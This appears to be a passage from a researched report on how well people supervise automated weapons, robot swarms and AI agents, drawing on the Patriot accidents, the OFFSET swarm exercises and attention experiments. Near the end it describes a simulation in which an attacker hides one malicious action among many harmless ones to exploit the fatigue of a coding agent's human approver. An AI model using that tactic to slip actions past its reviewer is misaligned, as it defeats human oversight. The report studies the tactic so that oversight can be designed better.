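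After this accident, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, apparently so that someone could check again before anything fired. Hawley describes how that safeguard failed less than two weeks later. Radar interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

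### Inattention, trust or lack of time

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence base at Fort Bliss, worried about a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot operators. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

However, operators in both accidents responded to what they saw on their displays, whereas vigilance experiments measure missed signals. The first crew noticed the symbol, queried it and acted on it. The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so the aircraft would probably have survived if the crew had hesitated. In the second accident, the tactical director also responded to the display, but had forgotten or never knew which mode the batteries were in. Hours of boredom may have left both crews poorly prepared to understand what was happening, but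 the published findings don't measure how closely they had been watching.

Misplaced trust in the system explains more. The Patriot crews were complacent because the Army had misinformed them. The inquiry found that the Army trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but this information never reached operator training.

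They also had little chance to find out for themselves. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, counted some 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the war. The two mistaken engagements made up 18 percent of the 11 engagements but came to only about one in 20,000 flights, so a crew that watched friendly aircraft come and go would have thought the system nearly perfect. With up to 40 American firing units in the war, most crews probably never fired.

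The first crew had about one minute to decide according to the British inquiry, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley. The figures may cover different parts of the engagement, but the inquiry's deserves more weight because its board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley mentions the shorter time in passing. A minute might have been enough to ask the neighbouring battery about the track, if the crew had had any reason to doubt it.

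| Possible cause | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed signal | No, the crew saw the symbol and queried it | No, the director responded to the reported track |
| Too much trust | Yes, the crew had learned to accept the computer's classification | Partly, since commanders still relied on automatic mode |
| Too little time | Partly, with a minute or less to decide | Partly, since a launcher fired once it was ready |
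| Bad information | Yes, from failed equipment, missing codes and poor communications | Yes, from a false track and confusion about the mode |

These accidents therefore provide little support for either main claim about attention. Nobody has suggested that the crews stopped watching because they felt powerless, and the first crew had only one battery to supervise. The accidents do show that an attentive person with a working override can still fail to prevent a mistake.

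An Army board nevertheless recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the second accident for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley called this hindsight, because the crew had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command, which ran the war, said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

### What the Army changed

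*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) describes an Army briefing that blamed the problems on 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles. Operators had lost some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air. Bainbridge had predicted this sort of loss in process plants 20 years earlier.

The Army later accepted that the system could be wrong, added another level of oversight and taught operators to question its classifications. But conditions like those that caused the accidents were still common in a 2006 test of new software. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred when a test departed from its script.

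Hawley worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and knows the system unusually well. He had also warned the Army in 1992 about using the automatic mode, so he has some reason to see the accidents as proof that he was right. He thinks it is unrealistic to expect people monitoring such systems to stay vigilant for long periods. He would still keep the automatic mode, because an operator who had to approve every shot could not keep up with a large missile attack. He recommends longer training with difficult cases, so that crews learn when to doubt the system.

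### A hundred robots and one commander

The best-known exercises with large swarms were part of OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams sent small drones and ground robots to search and secure buildings at urban training sites. Hunt and colleagues, whose experiment on changing swarm sizes came up earlier, cite a study of the final exercise by the roboticist Julie Adams and colleagues, *Can a single human supervise a swarm of 100 heterogeneous robots?*

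Adams and colleagues used an algorithm to estimate the commander's overall workload from five components, including mental, visual and physical effort. The estimates often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions. The researchers concluded that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 robots.

Deploying a swarm is a different job from checking each robot in it. The commander chose a tactic, such as surrounding a building, and the software selected the robots and planned their routes. A commander could finish the mission without noticing that several robots had failed. The workload estimates can't show how many failures the commander missed, because they measure how hard someone is working.

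The commander also had help. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team divided the work into five roles. The commander set objectives and adjusted the plan but did not directly command the swarm. A swarm operator turned the plan into tactics and reported back. The other roles were health engineer, field operations officer and field support staff. Five people running 100 robots would average 20 robots each.

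If a commander did have to check all 100 robots for five seconds each, one round would take more than eight minutes. If silent failures became dangerous within ten seconds, the commander would catch only 3 percent of them under the earlier 3/N rule, because a failure would have to begin during the five-second look at that robot or in the ten seconds before it. Missing the rest mattered little in OFFSET, where the robots were cheap and unarmed. The Navy missile experiment is a better guide to the limit when each vehicle needs its own decisions, because people there did significantly worse with 16 missiles.

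### Drones and target lists in current wars

Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a campaign brief, says that armies are now deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine. This doesn't mean that one soldier supervises dozens of them. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported on Ukrainian troops whose software let a group of three drones decide among themselves when to strike. The mission took three people instead of nine, which is still one person per drone.

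The US military is planning for much larger numbers. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November 2026 about a new headquarters for the military's scattered drone programmes. The command is due to reach its initial capability by October 2027. Its mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", but the article doesn't give the number of drones each operator would supervise.

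A well-known account from Gaza describes people who had more targets than they could properly review, though they were checking a list of suspected militants rather than supervising weapons. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. An intelligence officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human". The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

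One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes each, the review would take about 770 shifts. An army that wants to act on the list within weeks needs many reviewers or very short reviews.

The officer's remark resembles the futility argument, since he felt that his review added nothing. But he also described being under pressure to work fast. His account can't show whether he would have looked longer if he had believed his judgement counted, or whether he would have done so if he had had more time. It is also one person's anonymous recollection.

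### Sharkey's levels of human control

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, has proposed five levels of human control over an attack:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software suggests a list of targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
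5. Software selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey regards the first level as ideal. It requires the person to know what is happening in the target area at the time of the attack, have enough time to think, and be able to call the attack off quickly. The second can be acceptable if the person has time to consider each target carefully. Sharkey rejects the third because people tend to accept what a computer recommends, and the fourth because an attack goes ahead if the person does nothing.

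Patriot's semi-automatic mode is roughly level 3, and its automatic mode is level 4. The Tornado accident supports Sharkey's concern about level 3, because the crew made a decision but relied on the computer's classification. It also shows that a person can formally start an attack without meeting Sharkey's conditions for level 1.

Campaigners often call for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced into the debate in 2013 and that has no agreed definition. Hawley describes a similar problem with "positive human control", a requirement that air defence systems such as Patriot had operated under for about 20 years. In his experience, developers and commanders could claim to meet it with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

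The argument for limiting engagements is that if someone must judge each attack, and a proper judgement takes a certain amount of time, one person can judge only so many attacks in an hour. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states limit how long autonomous weapons operate, over what area and at what scale, partly so that people can exercise judgement over each specific attack, but it did not propose numerical limits.

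### How much time each veto gets

A hypothetical example shows why it is hard to set the number of weapons one operator should supervise. Each weapon proposes a target every five minutes on average and attacks it 30 seconds later unless the operator vetoes the attack. The operator needs ten seconds to judge each target and has no other tasks.

| Weapons | Average time between proposals | Share of time spent reviewing | Time per target if all propose at once | Attacks nobody has judged |
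|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 s | 3% | 30 s | 0 |
| 3 | 100 s | 10% | 10 s | 0 |
| 6 | 50 s | 20% | 5 s | 3 |
| 12 | 25 s | 40% | 2.5 s | 9 |
| 24 | 12.5 s | 80% | 1.25 s | 21 |

The last two columns describe a burst in which every weapon finds a target at once, for example when a convoy comes into view. The operator can then judge only three targets properly, however many weapons there are.

With 12 weapons, nine of the 12 attacks in a burst would go ahead without anyone having judged them. If one proposed target in 20 is wrong, an average of 0.45 wrongful attacks would go ahead unjudged in each burst. A commander who looked only at average workload would still think the job manageable, because the operator is busy only 40 percent of the time, well below the 70 percent at which performance dropped in earlier studies.

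At Sharkey's third level, which requires approval, the operator would still judge only three targets in the first 30 seconds, and the other nine weapons would wait. That protects civilians from unreviewed attacks, as long as the operator doesn't start approving everything to clear the queue, as many users of coding agents do.

Limiting the number of weapons per person is therefore a rather crude solution. Three weapons would be safe in this example, but so would 24 if the software released no more than three proposals every 30 seconds. A limit on simultaneous engagements addresses the problem more directly, but it would also slow the attack. Such limits are easier to justify for attacks on people than for defence against a missile salvo, where holding fire could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

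The example also optimistically assumes that the operator recognises every wrong target after ten seconds and never gets bored. A longer wait between proposals would allow more time for each decision but make vigilance harder to maintain.

### Judgement before launch

One objection to counting vetoes is that people can make the important decisions before launch. The United States argued in a 2018 paper for the UN talks that people can exercise judgement over the use of force without manually controlling the weapon, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it.

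The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argued in 2019 that focusing on the person who releases a weapon overlooks the many people who chose the target. The argument is based on how air forces already work. A pilot may drop a guided bomb on coordinates that other people have checked, without seeing the target or knowing much about it.

If the 12 weapons are all going to attack the same column, a planner can examine the column once in advance, for half an hour if necessary, instead of judging 12 vehicles in 30 seconds. On this view, adding weapons needn't reduce the quality of the judgement, because more weapons don't require more judgements.

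Planning can fail because the situation may change after the planner has finished. If civilians enter the target area once every ten hours on average, the chance that some arrive is about 2.5 percent during a 15-minute attack and 26 percent during a three-hour patrol. Planning is therefore a much better substitute for supervision when the weapons operate briefly in a small area, which is why the Red Cross wants limits on duration and area as well as scale.

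Planners can also make mistakes, even with plenty of time. The people who set Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles had far longer than a minute but still made them too broad for Iraq. The people who planned the Tornado's routes also failed to account for where the Patriot batteries were. Better planning would probably have saved the aircraft, so the case supports moving attention to the planning stage. But it gives no reason to think that a plan can work without someone who can notice when it is wrong.

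### What US and UN rules require

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise.

One of the directive's definitions could still restrict how many weapons one operator supervises. An "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon must allow an operator to intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. In the worked example, an operator with 24 weapons could not do this during a burst. Whether a real system meets the definition would therefore depend partly on how many weapons its operator has, although the directive doesn't explain how to test this.

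The policy may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered an update within 90 days, then yearly reviews. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update, including any change that limited operators' ability to exercise judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says the update was still pending in late July.

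Congress has considered writing part of the policy into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the bill doesn't define.

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. A group of experts spent three years preparing possible rules. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that, at one discussion of the draft, a delegation called for a ban on systems that don't allow meaningful human control. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

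Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the member states met in November but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. The talks have therefore produced no binding limit on the number of weapons one person may supervise.

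In an earlier report, from 2023, the expert group said that states should comply with the laws of war partly by limiting the duration, area and scale of an autonomous weapon's operation. A state could use that as a reason to restrict how many attacks one operator oversees, but it could just as well limit the total number of attacks and leave one person in charge of them all.

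## Trials of ways to keep supervisors attentive

Under the US and UN rules, armies can still decide how many weapons each operator supervises. Giving operators fewer systems would leave them more attention for each system, but it takes more people. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to help one person supervise the same number better. The right remedy depends on the problem. An alarm could help an operator who has too many robots to watch, but not one whose stop button doesn't work. A rest break might revive a bored operator, but it wouldn't solve either of those problems.

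### Alarms

In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested alarms on 30 people, who each used six robots to search a simulated building for disaster victims. They had to spot victims in the robots' camera pictures and steer stuck robots back onto their routes. In one 15-minute session they had to notice the stuck robots themselves, and in another a panel marked every robot in trouble. Failed robots waited a total of 1,210 seconds to be selected without alarms and 933 seconds with them, a 23 percent reduction. People found about as many victims either way.

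*Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether warnings help more when there are more robots. It analysed data from 21 people who watched three or six simulated robots follow winding paths across a map. Every five seconds a robot began to stray, and six seconds later it either corrected itself or stopped. In half the runs, a warning icon appeared when a robot strayed.

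People took 1.2 seconds longer to correct a robot when they supervised six robots than when they supervised three, but warnings made them about as quick with either number, although each run lasted only two and a half minutes.

Alarms in both experiments marked every failure, which real alarms don't. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people supervised three automated displays that were 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, which makes sense because only a false alarm prompts the operator to look. They did worse when they were busier. They divided their attention about equally among the displays, so the least reliable one didn't get the extra checking it needed.

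*Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) compared robot alarms that were 90 percent reliable with alarms that were 50 percent reliable. People resolved failures more successfully with the more reliable alarms, but these alerted them more often, which added to their workload. Chien et al. (2018) explain that the software in the less reliable version of this design failed to report half of the robots' failures. An overall success rate can't show how many of those unreported failures people found themselves.

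Depending on an alarm matters more when operators would have caught more failures without it. Suppose the hospital operator stops looking around once an alarm is installed, but responds to every alarm in time. By the earlier 3/N rule, this operator caught 60 percent of silent failures with five robots and 15 percent with twenty before the alarm was added. The alarm is therefore an improvement only if it detects more than 60 percent of these failures with five robots, but with twenty it needs to detect only more than 15 percent, so even a poor alarm would help.

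### One robot at a time

When several alarms are on at once, software could choose for the operator by showing one failed robot and holding back the rest until the operator has dealt with it. Lewis and colleagues tested this in a third session with their 30 participants, showing the oldest alarm first. Failed robots waited 1,120 seconds in total, a time between those for the sessions with all the alarms and with none. Every failure was equally hard to fix, so the researchers had expected the order to make no difference.

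In a second experiment, another 30 people supervised eight robots, and some failures took longer to fix than others. One version of the software always showed the quickest repair first, which in theory completes the most jobs.

| Display | Failures fixed | Victims missed |
|---|---|---|
| All alarms at once | 17.8 | 15 |
| One alarm, quickest repair first | 17.0 | 13 |
| One alarm, oldest first | 15.7 | 11 |

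The missed victims had appeared on camera, but no one had marked them. Like silent faults, they triggered no alarm. People who saw all the alarms fixed the most robots but missed the most victims, even though the researchers had told them that finding victims was their main job. Lewis and colleagues suggest that monitoring and choosing between alarms left less attention for the cameras. People also found the full panel more frustrating.

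Every session in this experiment had alarms, so it can't show whether alarms in general make people miss more of what has no alarm. It does show that the way software presents its alarms can affect how much they miss. A hospital that compared the displays only by how many stuck robots people rescued would have chosen the full panel, even though people missed the most victims when using it.

### Software that picks the robot

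Operators aren't always good at deciding where to direct their attention. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) had 16 people use two, four, six and eight robots to collect objects from a simulated maze within eight minutes. People scored highest with four to six robots. When given eight, they could have done as well by leaving two outside the maze, but only three people used fewer. Most sent in more robots than they could manage and had to rush to get them out at the end.

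The researchers then built a model to calculate which robot the operator should help next. Twelve new people used it with eight robots. In one session they chose for themselves, in another the software highlighted a suggestion, and in a third the software chose.

Their scores didn't differ significantly. When the software chose, people found the work less demanding but spent 1.6 seconds longer on each robot than when they chose for themselves, partly because they had to work out what it had been doing. Eight of the 12 liked this version least, and eight liked the suggestions best. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

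The model's predictions also failed because a computer upgrade made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the time people needed for one search task from 20 seconds to 15. Software that tells an operator where to look could fail in the same way after a similarly minor change in a hospital.

Even good guidance may not help. Lewis, Chien and colleagues argue in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* that aids sometimes fail because people get guidance in a form they find hard to follow. A suggestion to help robot 14 might work better if it also showed where the robot was and what had happened to it.

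### Sharing the robots

Whetten and colleagues compared 16 people working alone with 16 pairs in a simulated search for explosives. The harder version had 14 robots, some looking for bombs inside buildings and others sweeping for mines outdoors. Pairs found an average of 30.5 mines, hardly more than the 28 that people working alone found. But each member of a pair answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander than a person working alone did, and felt under less time pressure.

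So the second person added spare attention more than output. The extra attention could help in jobs where someone must notice silent faults, but the experiment didn't test whether people would use it that way. Pairs found more mines when one person ran most of the minesweepers, so dividing up the robots may work better than having both people watch all of them.

When two people watch the same thing, each may do less, as in the chemical-plant simulations described earlier. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey report in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* that in one of these simulations, people working alone fully checked an average of 112 of 144 automated decisions, while those who thought they had a partner fully checked 85. Over time, people working alone checked slightly more and the others slightly less.

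Together, a pair covered 125 decisions. They would have covered about 137 if each had checked independently and as often as people working alone. The automation made no errors, so this experiment measured only how much people checked.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which the automation did fail. People who expected to be evaluated only as a team found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. Those who expected individual feedback after the experiment found about as many as people working alone, and pairs then did better than one person. Expecting feedback was enough to change how people worked, but an employer would eventually have to give it, or operators would stop expecting it.

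### Rest breaks

Mackworth's participants recovered fully after a half-hour break. *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) found that a break of less than two minutes can help. In the larger of its two experiments, 521 students watched small ovals flash on a screen and pressed a key when one appeared slightly further from the centre than usual. After about three and a half minutes, some rested while others kept watching or did a different task.

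The researchers measured how well students told targets from other ovals on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Students who rested improved from 0.86 to 0.91, while those who kept watching fell from 0.87 to 0.83. Students who switched to a different monitoring task, watching for a particular letter, scored almost the same as before. In the smaller experiment, with 266 students, again only rest improved detection. Moving an operator from the robots to the door cameras may therefore help less than a rest.

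The resting students could see how much of their break was left. Helton and Russell point out that a break of unknown length can become another vigilance task, because the person keeps waiting for the signal to resume. An operator who spends a break listening for a call might not recover much. A proper break also requires someone else to take over the robots, and that person needs time to learn what the robots are doing.

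These students saw about nine targets a minute and worked for only a few minutes, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit of a two-minute break would last on a night shift.

### Chimes and planted targets

A simpler idea is to remind people to look. Mkrtchyan and colleagues had nine students each supervise four vehicles in two four-hour sessions, and in one session they played doorbell-like chimes through the students' headphones. The chimes came more often at some times than at others, in a pattern based on the behavior of the man who had come second in Hart's experiment by repeatedly turning back to his mission.

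The chimes made no significant difference to the students' scores, which were, if anything, lower with chimes. Some students found the chimes confusing because they were already looking at the screen. The exception was the most distracted student, whose attention rose and fell with the chimes. He scored above the group's average in the session with chimes and below it in the one without.

Mkrtchyan and colleagues concluded that alerts can be useful for people who are often distracted. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The student scored lower with the chimes, which came in his first session. Even if the chimes had no effect on anyone, nine separate tests at the usual threshold would produce at least one significant result about 37 percent of the time.

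Planted targets could help with a different problem: people who rarely find anything tend to miss more. Some X-ray machines at security checkpoints insert pictures of threats into images of luggage to keep screeners in practice. In *CCTV*, a study in the *Security Journal*, 73 people watched 90 minutes of video from an industrial plant. One group saw ordinary video, another saw it with generic graphic objects inserted, and a third saw it with inserted objects related to the events they were looking for. The inserted objects seemed to make people more alert, but the effect wasn't statistically significant. With about 24 people in each group, only a large improvement would have been likely to reach significance.

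The hospital could plant fake jams on the operator's map. They would need to look like real ones, or the operator would learn to spot them. Each fake would also take up the operator's time, and the operator might dismiss a real jam as a test.

### Feedback on the operator's work

Adams tested whether feedback could train people to monitor better. Three groups of 15 watched a display of six symbols for three hours on each of four days, with a signal about once a minute. After each response on the first two days, the experimenter told people in one group how their speed compared with their own best average so far. A second group heard only the number of the symbol that had changed, which confirmed that the experimenter had received the response. The third group heard nothing.

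The group that was told how fast it responded was faster than the other two on all four days, including the two after the feedback had stopped. Simply acknowledging responses made no difference. Every group averaged under about two and a half seconds, so the gain was probably no more than a second. All three groups still slowed down during each session.

This feedback told people how fast they had responded but not what their response had changed, so it is only indirect evidence about operators who doubt that they make a difference. The new software for the statistics tutors came closer, but it combined several changes and nobody measured the tutors' attention. A better test would show some operators what happened to each robot they stopped, tell others nothing, and compare how many later failures each group noticed.

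Such feedback could also backfire if the stop signal usually arrives too late, so the hospital would need to fix the delay first.

### Asking for approval less often

Many users of coding agents approve requests without reading them, so asking about more actions may not make an agent safer. Turan (2026) explored this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using a computer simulation of a reviewer rather than human participants.

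In the model, software gives each action a risk score. Actions below a chosen score go ahead, and the reviewer gets a request to approve each of the others. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C requests. After that, each further request lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, until it reaches 20 percent. For request number n, the chance is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

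Suppose C is 25 and an agent proposes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous. The software ranks the actions by risk fairly well, and the dangerous ones are spread evenly through the requests.

| Requests | Dangerous actions among them | Average chance of catching one | Caught | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 100% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 9 | 94% | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 | 4.4 |

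Asking the reviewer about every action lets through almost three times as many dangerous actions as asking about only the riskiest 40. But this depends on how well the software ranks actions by risk. If it picked 40 at random, they would include only four dangerous ones on average, and the reviewer would catch 3.8 of them. Reviewing every action would then catch more dangerous actions, even with a tired reviewer.

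Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, chosen to include many difficult cases. With C at 25, asking about every action let 57 percent of the dangerous actions through. The best policy was to ask about 64 percent of the actions, which let 42 percent of the dangerous actions through. With C at 50, the best policy was to ask about 72 percent.

The model also suggests that an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40 percent of the time if the software asked the supervisor to review 88 percent of them. If it asked for review of 26 percent, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

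These results follow from the assumed decline in the reviewer's attention, which Turan didn't fit to data from people. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh. Anthropic's testers, for example, refused only about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session. The reviewer's attention also never recovers in the model, so the model can't be used to test whether a short break would be better than asking less often.

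### Tests on rare, unannounced faults

The faults that worry the hospital operator are rare, and no software announces them. The trials differ in how closely they match this.

| Remedy | Result | How often events came | Announced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings on straying robots | Faster corrections | Every 5 seconds | Yes |
| One alarm at a time | Fewer missed victims, but fewer repairs | More than one repair a minute | Repairs yes, victims no |
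| Software that picks the robot | No significant gain in score | Constant requests | Yes |
| Individual feedback for pairs | Removed the 25% loss in failures found | – | No |
| Rest of under two minutes | Better detection | About nine a minute | No |
| Chimes | No overall benefit | Six targets in four hours | Partly |
| Planted targets on camera | No significant benefit | – | No |
| Feedback on speed | Faster responses | One a minute | No |
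| Fewer approval requests | Safer in a simulation | – | Yes, for risks the software recognises |

Only the trial of chimes had events anywhere near as rare as real failures, and it had nine participants. Individual feedback for people working in pairs produced the clearest improvement in finding failures that the automation didn't announce. But those participants made repeated checks throughout the session, whereas the hospital operator with twenty robots has a silent failure only about once every 50 hours.
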